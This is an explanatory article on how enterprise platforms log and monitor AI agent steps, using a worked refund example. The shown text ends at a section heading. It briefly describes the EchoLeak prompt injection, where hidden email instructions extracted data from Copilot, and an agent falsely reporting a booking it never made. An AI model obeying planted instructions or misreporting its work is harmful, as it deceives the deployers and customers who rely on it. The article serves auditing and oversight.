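# Audit trails and real-time monitoring of AI agent steps in enterprise platforms

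## What an agent step is and what a record of it is for

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change other systems. Companies use agents to answer customers, update sales records and move work between departments. Many run them on a *platform*, a vendor's product such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Salesforce Agentforce that supplies a log store, dashboards and the software around the model. Engineers use the platform's records to find faults, and supervisors use them to watch agents at work. An *audit trail* has the more demanding purpose of letting someone who was not present establish who did what, when and on whose authority.

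Often nobody is present when an agent takes a step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as of December 2025. On six of the enterprise platforms among them, a deployed agent could start on a trigger, such as a new email or a changed database entry, and finish the task without human involvement.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes in an online shop's chat window that a $140 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for its use. Under the shop's rules, a staff member must approve any refund above $100. This example expands on a refund task in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents. The *harness* is the code between the model and everything else. It sends the model its prompts, carries out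 its tool calls and usually writes the record.

| | What happens | What carries it out | Where a record arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's message arrives | Platform | Platform |
| 2 | The model receives the shop's instructions, the message and a list of tools, and returns a request to look up the order | Model, on its provider's servers | Harness; perhaps the model provider |
| 3 | The order database returns the price and delivery date | Harness and database | Harness; the database's access log |
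| 4 | The model receives that result and returns a request to refund $140 | Model | Harness; perhaps the model provider |
| 5 | The rule holds the refund, and an employee approves it | Harness and employee | Platform |
| 6 | The payment company moves the money | Harness and payment company | Harness; the payment company's ledger |
| 7 | The model returns a reply, which goes to the customer | Model and harness | Harness; the customer's copy of the chat |

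Each row is a *step*, and together the rows make up a *run*, which is everything the agent does in response to one request or trigger. Row 6 has a *side effect*, a change outside the run that remains even if someone deletes the chat. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on identifying web agents, describes the same loop, in which the agent observes the current state, reasons about the next step, acts through a tool and uses the feedback in its next decision.

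The model only receives and returns text. The harness queries the database, moves money and writes log entries, so in most cases the component that acted also recorded the action. The database's access log, the payment ledger and the customer's copy of the chat are *independent records*, meaning accounts of the same run from parties or processes that the harness does not control.

The terms for recording steps come from ordinary software monitoring, particularly OpenTelemetry, an open standard for *instrumentation* (code that makes software emit records of its own operation). In OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a *span* represents a single unit of work. The span for row 6 would hold a name, start and end times, attributes such as the tool's name and the amount, and a link to the operation that caused it. The spans of one run form a tree called a *trace*, whose root span covers the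 request from start to finish.

The boundary between one agent step and the next is a convention, so two dashboards can show different numbers of steps for the same refund. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) count tool calls, approval decisions, delegation requests and external side effects as agent actions, and they deliberately leave the model's raw reasoning out of the record. The meaning of "harness" also varies. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* includes the model's instructions in it.

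Even a full trace is only an account of the run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which holds outputs, tool calls and intermediate results, from the outcome, which is the final state of the systems the agent acted on. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. For the refund, the outcome is in the payment company's ledger, and a final message in row 7 reporting success is not evidence that the refund was made.

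### What each party can see

The refund passed through four organisations, and none of them saw all of it.

The model provider received a prompt in rows 2, 4 and 7, so it had the complaint and the order details as text. The only information it received about the payment was the harness's report in the next prompt. The contract determines whether the provider still holds any of this a week later. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default.

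The platform vendor's harness handled every message and tool call, so the vendor could in principle record nearly the whole run, but it does not know whether the employee who clicked "approve" had the authority to do so. The shop knows this and owns the order database, but it sees only the parts of the run that the vendor's dashboards show. Staufer and colleagues describe this split in HubSpot's Breeze agents, where the platform vendor cannot anticipate every setting in which customers use an agent and the deployer cannot inspect the underlying model's behaviour.

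The payment company sees the least, only a credential, an amount and a time. It may not know that an agent made the call.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this scattering as a structural feature of realistic deployments, because people also copy agent outputs into reports, emails and ticketing systems that strip out the details of how the agent produced them. Outsiders see even less. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues tried to diagnose it from public advisories but could not determine whether the model had failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces.

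*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work of logging among three parties: developers build the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and, where several agents work together, the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that passes work between agents) keeps the trail coherent across organisations.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs: the 2024 proposal

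*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for giving each party a better view. It uses "deployer" to mean whoever operates an AI system and serves it to users, which in the refund run is largely the platform vendor. The paper assesses three measures.

An *agent identifier* is a marker on an agent's outputs. It could be a simple header on a request to another company's system, such as a refund request to a payment company. The payment company would then know that an agent had sent the request, and could look up an attached "agent card" listing the agent's permissions, its underlying system and the people answerable for it. It could also refuse agents that lack some security guarantee.

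*Real-time monitoring* is automated analysis of activity as it happens, so that someone can flag or stop a problem. Chan and colleagues think it works best for enforcing clear rules, such as limits on tools, usage caps or bans on leaking sensitive data, because decisions must be immediate. Real-time monitoring does not require stored logs. For example, a filter in a messaging app can delete a harmful message even if no one keeps the chat history.

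*Activity logs* are inputs and outputs that deployers and tool providers store for attribution and forensics after an incident. They would log riskier activities in more detail. Because some harms appear late, they may have to keep the logs long after the agent is gone.

The paper presents these as options and does not call for immediate adoption. The main concern it raises is privacy, because if agents take over much of what people do, a record of an agent's activity comes close to being a record of its user's activity.

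By the end of 2025 uptake was patchy. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of their 30 agents published a stable name and address range that websites could use to verify them, while 6 presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Ten agents provided detailed action traces, and 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit. For many enterprise agents, it was unclear from public documents whether a customer could monitor a single run. These counts are based on public documents and demos, not experimental testing, so some agents may have undocumented features that were not counted.

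### Three kinds of record

Vendors use "log", "trace" and "audit trail" loosely, and buyers can easily take a record made for one purpose as fit for another.

*Debugging telemetry* helps engineers find out why software misbehaves, and a sample is often enough for that. If the platform keeps 5% of traces, there is a 95% chance that it has none for this particular refund. Telemetry systems also lose some data by design. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.4.0*, which governs how programs send telemetry to a collector, requires a client to drop data that the server rejects with a non-retryable error. Privacy settings can remove more. On *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific workflows, usage metrics always reach the operator, but traces with prompts and tool arguments exist only for users who have opted in. For the refund, good telemetry would include the duration of each call,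 the tokens used and any error from the payment company. It might well lack the customer's words, and it wouldn't need the approver's name for debugging.

A *security log* records who accessed what. Particular Software, which makes messaging software, documents one that it calls an "audit trail". It lists allowed and denied authorisation decisions, with denials at a higher warning level so that administrators can set alerts on them. For row 6, a log of this type would contain one line recording that the support agent's service account used its refund permission at 14:32 and that the system allowed it. The log would omit the complaint, and it would also omit the approval unless the approval system wrote to the same log. A refund to the wrong customer would look the same as a correct one.

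An *audit trail* has to let an outsider reconstruct the run. For the refund, it must include at least the request, the rule in force, the approver and what the approver saw, and the call to the payment company and its result. Ordinary telemetry shows an operator what resources a program used. According to *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), an agent's record must also show why an action took place and whether it was allowed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, points out that manipulated text in an agent's context may exist only before or during execution, so a platform that does not capture it then cannot recover it from the agent later.

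The three can share a format and even a pipeline, but their guarantees differ. The documentation of one open-source library, *Audit Logging*, tells developers to exempt critical audit events from sampling. ApeiroRA's *Audit Log Proof of Concept for OpenTelemetry* is part of an effort to make the standard fit for audit use, which implies that its members did not think it was fit already. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that the three differ in whom they require people to trust. Current observability tools help cooperative operators debug, and they are built on the assumption that logs can be changed and that a single party both writes and reads them. In a dispute over the refund, the party that wrote the log may be under suspicion.

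### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often conflate. *Accountability* is the goal. A system reaches it when an auditor can work out whether it followed the rules and, if it broke one, who or what was responsible. *Auditability* is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing behaviour and reaching a verdict from that evidence. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

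The paper defines a verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c the context in which it occurred, ν the finding (comply or violate), r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. If any element is missing, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy. For example, the shop requires prior approval for refunds above $100. If the platform's log has no field for approvals, an auditor can read every prompt and every payment and still find neither compliance nor violation. The paper marks this third result ⊥, "undecidable", and proves that when no relevant step records a field that a policy depends on, nobody can decide from the record whether the policy was followed, however many events the log holds. The paper therefore argues that observability is not enough, since a dashboard of prompts and tool names can omit approvals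 and the identity of callers.

The proposition is sound, but it covers only rules that a machine can check. The larger claim is partly true by definition. The paper's formal account of accountability requires an auditor to reach the finding from the record alone, so a system without an adequate record fails. In the looser, more common sense, the shop can be accountable for the refund with no trace at all, because its bank statement shows the payment and it bears the loss for choosing to use the agent. Prevention doesn't require an archive either, as the monitoring that Chan and colleagues describe shows. Answering any question about how the run went does require a record, such as whether the employee approved before the money moved, or whether the model, the harness or the shop's own settings were at fault. Nian and colleagues support their case with measurements of their own tools, and they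 acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit of any deployed system.

Enterprises also need a way to review the records they keep. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes reusing existing telemetry for governance, provided that something exists to read the signals, interpret them and act on them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents can produce detailed records automatically, but work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. *LEDGER* (2026) treats capture and review as separate layers, and builds a graph that leads a human reviewer from an agent's claim ("refund issued") to the recorded evidence for it.

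Acting on a record can be harder than reading it. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 systems they studied, and on enterprise platforms, sometimes the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A shop manager who sees a refund going wrong in a live trace may have to choose between letting it finish and shutting down customer support.

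## What the record of one step should contain

Someone who reviews a refund months later can use only the fields the platform stored at the time. A slightly more complicated refund than the $140 one shows which fields it should store. A customer of a European shop asks for €480 back because an espresso machine arrived cracked. The shop lets its agent refund up to €250 on its own, and an employee must approve anything larger. The agent tries to issue the refund immediately, the platform blocks the call, a supervisor approves the refund, and the agent tries again.

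### The fields and the questions they answer

The record should identify who acted and for whom. It needs the agent's version as well as its name, because a shop may change an agent every week without renaming it. For the refund, the record should include both the customer who requested it and the shop's service account, which the agent used to pay it with the shop's money. If one agent passed the work to another, the record should include every handoff, back to the person or event that started the work. The record should also name the component that wrote it, because a harness's own log is weaker evidence about the harness than a log from a separate gateway.

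To put the steps in order, a reviewer needs each step's start and end times, along with identifiers for the run, the step and the parent step that caused it. Times alone can give the wrong order because clocks on different machines may disagree, but parent identifiers do not depend on clocks. Start times are needed because an agent could begin a payment call before receiving the required approval and finish it afterward, and a reviewer with only the end times would not see the violation.

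The input fields record the model's instructions, the conversation, anything the model retrieved, and the source of each piece. The source matters because the model receives all of this as text, and "Refund in full" could be a request from the customer or an attack that a stranger planted in the order notes. If the log keeps only the assembled prompt, a reviewer may not be able to tell which it was. Some platforms also store the model's stated reasoning, which may not accurately explain why it acted.

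For the action, the record needs to include the tool and the exact arguments that reached the target system. "Issued refund" alone could mean €48 or €480, to the original card or a new one. Harnesses sometimes fill in defaults or convert values before making the call, and when the call differs from the model's request, both are worth keeping.

The record should show what the agent was allowed to do as well as what it was technically able to do, because the service account may permit a refund of any size even when the shop's rule does not. This requires recording the permission used, the rule and its version, the result of the check, and any approval or refusal by a person. For an approval, the record should also include the approver, the time, the exact action they approved, and what was on the screen when they clicked. Without the exact action, an approval for €480 could later be mistaken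 for an approval of something else.

The outcome fields hold the result or error and, for a side effect, the identifier the target system gave it. For example, a payment company's refund number lets a reviewer check the harness's record against a ledger the harness doesn't control. The wording of the result should distinguish accepted from completed, since a payment company may accept a refund today and complete it three days later.

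Finally, the record should include the step's configuration, meaning the versions of the model, prompt and tools. These fields help a reviewer decide whether a recent change caused a fault and which other runs that change may have affected. A rerun with the same configuration may still produce a different result, because a model can give different outputs for the same input.

### Refused, failed and retried calls

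A refused call changes nothing, so a log that records only changes will omit it. Yet the refusal is the best evidence that the shop's limit worked, and a string of refusals may be the first sign of a manipulated agent or a badly written prompt. The record should include the arguments the agent tried to use and the rule that blocked the call. *Agent Audit Trail*, a logging format proposed by Sharif (2026), requires software to log a denial before the action could have run, on the grounds that a denial logged afterwards is no evidence that anything enforced it.

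The record should distinguish between an error and a missing response instead of labeling both "failed". If the payment company returns an error, the money probably did not move. If it returns nothing within 30 seconds, the harness cannot determine whether the money moved, so the only accurate entry is "no answer after 30 seconds".

If the harness retries a refund, each attempt needs its own record, with a link to the earlier attempt and a request key. The key is an identifier that stays the same across attempts so that the payment company can recognise a repeat. If the platform merges the attempts into one row marked "success", a double refund can look like a single one.

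### The refund as six records

To save space, the table below omits these fields, which all six records share: run R-7301 on 8 September 2026; `refund-agent` version 3.2; service account `support-eu`; request from signed-in customer C-2210; prompt version 18; refund tool version 5; and the exact model release. The harness wrote every record except record 4, which came from the shop's approval system. A full trace would give each model call its own record, but here each call is part of the row it led to. The time is when the step began.

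| No. | Time | Linked to | Input and its source | Action and exact arguments | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | – | Chat message M-1 and a photo, from the customer | Start the run | Customer's signed-in session | Run started |
| 2 | 14:02:14 | 1 | Message M-1 | Look up order 8841 | Permission to read orders | Espresso machine, €480, bought by C-2210 |
| 3 | 14:02:19 | 2 | Message M-1; order data from record 2 | Refund €480 on order 8841 to the original card | Permission to issue refunds; refund rule, version 4: approval above €250 | Platform refused the call before it ran; approval required |
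| 4 | 14:09:41 | 3 | Screen with M-1, the photo, the order and the amount | Approve the refund in record 3, once | Employee E-17, a supervisor who may approve up to €1,000 | Approved |
| 5 | 14:09:43 | 3, 4 | Approval from record 4 | Refund €480 on order 8841 to the original card; request key K-93 | Permission to issue refunds; approval in record 4 | Payment company accepted refund RF-5519 |
| 6 | 14:09:47 | 5 | Result from record 5 | Tell the customer that €480 is on its way | Permission to message this customer | Chat system delivered message M-2 |

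An outsider can establish from these rows that the customer who requested the refund had bought the machine, that the limit stopped the first attempt, that a supervisor with sufficient authority approved this exact refund, and that the payment followed two seconds later. The rows do not prove that the machine was cracked or that the money reached the customer's account.

### Removing one field at a time

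Each row below removes one field from the otherwise complete record.

| Field removed | Question that the record can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Customer's identity, all records | Did the person who asked for the money buy the machine? |
| Agent version, all records | Did this behaviour begin with release 3.2? |
| Prompt version, all records | Had the shop told the agent to offer a repair first? |
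| Source of the input, record 3 | Did the request for €480 come from the customer or from text in the order data? |
| Rule version, record 3 | Was the limit €250 on that day? |
| Time, record 4 | Did E-17 approve before the money moved? |
| Approver, record 4 | Did someone with enough authority approve? |
| Screen contents, record 4 | Did the approver know the amount and see the photo? |
| Link to record 4, record 5 | Did the platform check the approval before it paid? |
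| Exact arguments, record 5 | Did the agent pay the amount, and to the card, that E-17 approved? |
| Request key, record 5 | If a second call followed, was it a repeat or a new refund? |
| Refund number, record 5 | Which entry in the payment company's ledger belongs to this run? |

Several of the missing fields can be recovered from other records. The payment company's ledger holds the amount and the card, and the shop's release notes may show which agent version was live on 8 September. Other fields can't be recovered after the run ends, especially what the approver's screen showed and the exact text the model received. If a shop can record only some of the fields, it should start with those.

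If someone deleted the whole of record 3 afterwards, the gap in the numbering and the links from records 4 and 5 would reveal the deletion. But if the platform never logged refused calls, the numbering would have no gap and the approval would link to record 2, so nothing would look missing. The five records would describe an agent that looked up an order, obtained approval and paid. A reviewer could conclude that the agent had respected the limit unprompted, when in fact it had tried to pay without approval and the platform had stopped it.

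### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's *semantic conventions* are the closest thing to a shared format for these records. They fix the names and meanings of the attributes on a span, so that one company's dashboard can read another company's data. According to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database vendor Greptime, a working group formed in April 2024 to write conventions for generative AI. It began with model calls and later added agents and tools.

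Three operations cover most of an agent's run. An `invoke_agent` span covers the agent's whole piece of work, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives it attributes for the agent's identifier, name and version and for the conversation it belongs to. A `chat` span covers one model call. An `execute_tool` span covers one use of a tool. The refund would produce a tree like this, with notes on the right:

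```
invoke_agent refund-agent
├── chat                          requests the order
├── execute_tool look_up_order
├── chat                          requests the refund; platform refuses
├── chat                          requests the refund again, after approval
├── execute_tool issue_refund
└── chat                          writes the reply
```

Every span records its times and a link to its parent, so the format handles order well, and it can do so even across companies. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tool servers. By default, the agent and the server produce two unconnected traces. If both pass along a shared trace identifier, Greptime explains, the server's span appears beneath the agent's. For the refund, a payment company that ran an MCP server could add a span written by its own software to the same tree.

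OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the attributes of `chat` and `execute_tool` spans and grades each one as required, conditionally required, recommended or opt-in. The only attributes required on every `chat` span are the names of the operation and the model provider, and the provider name may be wrong if the request goes through a proxy. The requested model is conditionally required. The model that responded, the token counts and the reason the model stopped are recommended. Recording both model names is useful because a request for a general name such as `gpt-4o` can be handled by a dated release such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

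The only attributes required on an `execute_tool` span are the operation's name and, if the call failed, an error type. The tool's name is a recommended attribute, though since version 1.41 the conventions have also included it in the span's name. The call identifier, also recommended, lets a reader match the tool's execution to the model's request for it.

Recording the instructions, conversation, model output, tool arguments and tool result is opt-in. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default because the text is often sensitive and large. A developer can record no content, put it on the spans, or store it separately and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, since a company can then give engineers the traces without giving them customers' messages.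 Instrumentation may also truncate the text, so opting in does not guarantee a complete prompt.

A separate `retrieval` operation likewise records an identifier for the data source when one applies, but it includes the query and the list of documents only on opt-in. A default trace can therefore show that the agent searched the shop's policy library without showing which policy it found.

#### Are the conventions stable?

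Shah (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, dated 22 June, that the working group stabilised the conventions that month, but both of OpenTelemetry's own specification pages give the status as "Development".

The conventions were still not stable in late August 2026. In June, the project moved them to their own repository, and Shah may have mistaken the move for a stabilisation. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, directs readers to the new repository. Wang (2026), writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI traffic, reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the repository was still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release. A copy of OpenTelemetry's front page for the repository lists no releases and has "TODO" where the schema's address should be. Shah's article also relies on `gen_ai.system`, an attribute that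 version 1.37 had already replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

Changes to OpenTelemetry's conventions matter more for an archive than for a dashboard. Version 1.37 changed how traces store conversations, replacing one event per message with three attributes for the instructions, the input and the output. OpenTelemetry asks instrumentation built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names until the user opts in to the new ones. A company that upgrades halfway through a year may therefore have two sets of names in one archive, and a search for one will miss the runs recorded under the other. Vendors also add their own variations. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a monitoring company, labels a model call `gen_ai.request` where the conventions use `chat`. Storing the version of the conventions with each trace takes little effort and saves later readers from guessing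 which one was used.

### What such a trace lacks as an audit record

With content capture off, the trace of the €480 refund would show the agent's name and version, the model, the token counts, the tools that ran and how long each took. It would contain no amount, order number, customer message or refund number. The supervisor's approval would appear as a gap of about seven minutes between two spans.

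The refused call might not get a span. The conventions describe `execute_tool` as the execution of a tool, so a harness that blocks a call before the tool runs can reasonably omit the span. The preceding `chat` span would show that the model had stopped to call a tool, but the tool's name and the €480 would be in the model's output, which is recorded only if the user opts in.

Turning on content capture restores much of this information. The record then includes the amount, in the tool call's arguments, and the refund number, if the payment tool included it in its result. But the refund number is inside free-form data, not in a field that a program can search for on every platform.

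The attribute tables for these operations have no field for the permission used, the rule checked, the person who approved, the party the agent acted for, or the identifier of a side effect in the target system. Wang's summary of the new repository in August mentions operations for planning, memory and workflows, but none for approvals. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the shop's €250 rule is undecidable from a default trace, and also from a trace with full content unless someone happened to write the approval into the prompt.

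Vendors can add their own attributes for approvals, and Wang recommends keeping them alongside the standard ones. This works on a single platform, but an auditor who reviews agents on three platforms would have to learn three vendor-specific names for the approver, which is the kind of translation work the conventions are supposed to remove.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* starts from the audit record. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Version 01 is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. Sharif, who works for a company called CyberSecAI, is the sole author and lists the intended status as "Standards Track", but the draft is so far only a proposal. According to its standard front matter, Internet-Drafts are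 suitable to cite only as "work in progress".

Every record in the format must have 12 fields:

- a record identifier, a timestamp and a session identifier
- the agent's identifier and version
- the type of action, such as a tool call, a decision or a delegation, and an object with its details
- the outcome: success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated
- a trust level, from L0 for an agent with no verified identity to L4
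- the previous record's identifier, and a hash of that record (a short fingerprint computed from its contents), which makes later changes detectable
- the record's phase, meaning whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action

The phase field is new in version 01. As Sharif acknowledges, a log could conform fully to version 00 and still give no evidence that a policy check had prevented anything. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft now requires a record before any action that moves money or changes outside data, and expects a second record afterwards with the result. Readers must interpret phase and outcome together, because "success" means that the system allowed the action if the record was written beforehand, and that the action worked if it was written afterwards.

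Optional fields cover much of what OpenTelemetry lacks. A decision record can identify the policy that governed the decision, and a denial can include reason codes. When the agent passes a case to a person, the record must include the reason and the recipient, and can include a hash of what that person received.

Even so, the format doesn't fully fit the €480 refund. None of its seven action types is a human approval. The supervisor's decision fits best in an optional object for a person who "intervened in or overrode the agent's action", but the draft advises recording a role or pseudonym there instead of a name. The shop would have to keep its own list of whom each pseudonym refers to. The format also has no field for the customer who made the request.

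The bigger difference is that the draft, to protect privacy, forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and stores hashes of them instead, including a hash of each tool call's arguments. A reviewer who has the original arguments can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed them, but cannot read from the hash alone that a refund was €480. The draft allows a separate, access-controlled store for the raw data, linked by record identifier, and reviewers can look up amounts only as long as that store exists.

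Hashing prompts instead of storing their text keeps the records small. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields, or about 10 to 20 megabytes a day for an agent that writes 10,000 records daily. At that size, storage is a weak reason to leave out an approver or a policy version.

The draft includes a worked example, a £500 transfer in six records, that shows some of the draft's faults. The amount appears only in a field for the action's estimated cost. The trail records the payment call but not the payment company's response, so it has neither a payment number nor a hash of the reply that would have contained one. One record is presented as predating a sanctions check, yet it includes how long the check took. The mandatory trust level relies on definitions in another draft by Sharif. A working group would probably catch these faults, but they give a buyer reason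 not to treat "conforms to the Agent Audit Trail" as a settled guarantee.

Set against the questions from the start of the section, the two formats compare as follows.

| Question | OpenTelemetry conventions | Agent Audit Trail draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version? | Yes, where available | Mandatory |
| For whom did it act? | No field | No field |
| In what order did the steps happen? | Parent identifiers, start and end times | Timestamp and previous record, both mandatory |
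| What did the model receive? | Full text, opt-in | Hash, optional |
| Which tool ran, with what arguments? | Tool name recommended; arguments opt-in | Tool name; hash of arguments |
| Which rule applied? | No field | Policy reference, optional |
| Who approved? | No field | Role or pseudonym, in an optional object for human intervention |
| What was the result? | Error type; full result opt-in | Outcome mandatory; hash of the tool's response |
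| Which entry in the target system? | Only inside the captured result | Only inside the separately stored response |
| Which model? | Requested and responding model | Optional |

Neither format alone would reproduce the six-record table. A shop could nearly reproduce it by using OpenTelemetry spans for order and configuration, storing the content separately, and adding approval records with its own fields for the requester, the rule and the refund number.

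### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose the customer had first written to a service agent, which answers all enquiries and cannot move money, and that agent had handed the case to the refund agent. Sentry's guide has an example of this structure, in which a research agent calls a tool named `transfer_to_writer` and the writer agent's work appears beneath that call. In the shop, the tree would be:

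```
invoke_agent service-agent
├── chat
└── execute_tool transfer_to_refunds
    └── invoke_agent refund-agent
        ├── chat
        └── execute_tool issue_refund
```

Information can change form when one agent hands a task to another. For example, the customer may write, falsely, that a supervisor has agreed to the refund, and the service agent may summarise the case as "machine cracked, supervisor agreed to €480". If the platform lets the refund agent treat that sentence as an approval, the refund agent's own records will contain an instruction from one of the shop's agents, a stated approval and a payment. Only the service agent's records will contain the customer's message, which is the source of the claim. The record of a hand-over therefore needs the exact text of the task and the source of each claim in it, and an approval should always be a link to an approval record rather than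 a phrase in a summary.

Delegation can also expand what a request can do. The service agent cannot issue refunds but the refund agent can, so after the hand-over a chat message can lead to a payment. The record should state the limits that came with the task, for example order 8841 only, at most €480, for this run only. It should also carry the customer's identity through to the payment call. Otherwise the payment appears under the refund agent's service account, and a reviewer has to work out from timing which conversation led to it.

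The OpenTelemetry tree links the two agents, so a reviewer can trace the payment back to the service agent's run, where the customer's request came in. This works only if the platform passes the trace identifier along at the hand-over. The OpenTelemetry conventions have no field for the limits on the task, and the task's text, like other content, is recorded only if that option is turned on.

By contrast, Sharif's draft specifies delegation in detail but does not reliably link one agent's records to another's. Its delegation record must identify the receiving agent and include that agent's trust level and a hash of the task. It can also list constraints and a time limit. But each agent keeps its own trail with its own clock, and the first record of every session must leave the field for a previous record empty. If an agent splits its work into parallel paths, the delegation record must refer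 to the new session, but the draft lists no delegation field for that reference. It also defines no field linking the new session back to the delegation record. A reviewer tracing the €480 payment backwards would reach the first record of the refund agent's session and find no standard field leading to the service agent or the customer.

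## How enterprise platforms record agent steps without custom code

When a shop runs its refund agent on a vendor's platform, the vendor's software writes most of the trace. The conversation, the payment call and the network traffic pass through different programs, so how much of the €480 refund appears in the trace depends on where the recording software is attached.

### Where recording can be attached

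The platform's *runtime*, the vendor's own harness, can record the most. Every prompt, reply and tool call passes through it, including tool calls it refuses, so it could write nearly all of the six refund records. However, it covers only agents built on that platform, and the vendor decides which fields to keep.

Companies that write their own agents usually record agent steps through a *library*. Their developers often start from an agent framework, which is ready-made code for the loop of model calls and tool calls. The framework signals when a model call starts or a tool returns, and the library turns those signals into spans. Microsoft offers such a library for LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and two of its own frameworks. If the developer's code contacts the payment company directly, without the framework's tool mechanism, the library doesn't record a tool call. It may still record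 a web request, but that span would have an address and no tool name.

A *gateway* is a separate program that forwards calls from the agent to its tools. It can record the €480 and the refund number, and refuse the first attempt. Because it runs apart from the harness, a bug in the harness doesn't corrupt its entries. But it won't have the customer's message unless the model's prompts also pass through it, and it misses any calls that reach a tool by another route.

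Security software on the *operating system* can detect agents and AI apps that nobody registered, but it records little detail. In an example from LevelBlue's *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365 [Part 1]*, a guide from a security services company, an employee opens ChatGPT in a browser. Microsoft's device security software can report the user, the machine, the addresses visited and the amount of data moved, but not the text of any prompt or reply. The refund would appear as a connection to the payment company at 14:09:43. The shop would also need to control the machine, so this method wouldn't work for an agent running in Salesforce's cloud.

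### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce's Agentforce records agent steps in its runtime and stores them in the Session Tracing Data Model. When Salesforce announced new monitoring tools in November 2025, it said that the data model logs every interaction, including user inputs, agent responses, reasoning steps, model calls and guardrail checks. The announcement includes customer testimonials to support this claim but no measurements.

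Salesforce records agent activity in linked tables called data model objects (DMOs). A *session* is one conversation. Salesforce's *AI Agent Session DMO* lists fields for the participant who started the session and the chat or phone call it came from. If several agents worked together, the session also links to the previous agent's session. An *interaction* is one turn of the conversation, and Salesforce's *AI Agent Interaction DMO* gives it a start time, a link to the previous turn and a trace identifier for following it across system components. Each *step* within a turn has its own start time and a span identifier, according to Salesforce's *AI Agent Interaction Step DMO*. The step table also has a field for the subagent at work, but its value can be `NOT_SET`, so a reviewer can't always tell from it which subagent took the step.

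Errors go into a separate log table. Salesforce's *Ai Agent Session Log DMO* lists tool, retrieval, guardrail, authentication and delegation as example categories. An error entry can link to another entry as its immediate cause, even one from a different session. If a refund failed because of an error in another agent's session, a reviewer could follow that link instead of comparing timestamps.

Salesforce keeps a table of "moments", which are parts of an agent session. Its *Ai Agent Moment DMO* lists the agent's name and version, along with summaries of the request and the response. A reviewer can use the table to check, for example, whether version 3.2 of an agent handled a refund. Reviewers should use the summaries only to find the right messages, because a summary can't replace the customer's own words.

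#### What the shop must switch on

None of this needs code, but an administrator has to turn on data collection on the "Einstein Audit, Analytics, and Monitoring Setup" page. Salesforce stores the traces in Data 360, its data platform.

Users can easily check whether the platform is recording agent steps. Remote OpenClaw's *Agentforce Observability*, an unofficial guide, recommends querying the session table for a single row and, if the query fails, checking whether the "Agentforce Activity" data stream is active. A shop should run this test before its agent issues the first refund.

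#### Getting a trace out

Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* documents an interface that returns a whole session as OpenTelemetry data. A program sends the session's identifier and receives the session's turns, messages, model calls, actions, quality scores and user feedback in a single trace. Monitoring tools such as Datadog and Splunk can read that format without conversion.

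The interface is still in beta, and it has several limits that matter for an archive:

- Each request returns one session. To export an hour's traffic, the shop must first query for a list of sessions and then request them one at a time, within Salesforce's standard rate limits.
- The shop has to pull the data. Salesforce plans a way to push it to other tools.
- The interface returns only sessions that began in the previous 72 hours.
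- It returns only the data that the requesting account may read, so an export under an account with narrow permissions can be incomplete.

The 72-hour export window opens when the session starts. Suppose a customer asks for a refund at 10:00 on Friday, and the session stays open until a supervisor approves it at 14:00 on Monday. By then 76 hours have passed, so the export will not return the session. The shop can still query the tables in Data 360, but it must assemble the trace itself. Recording needs no custom code, but regular export does, because someone has to write and maintain the program that fetches the sessions.

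### Microsoft Agent 365

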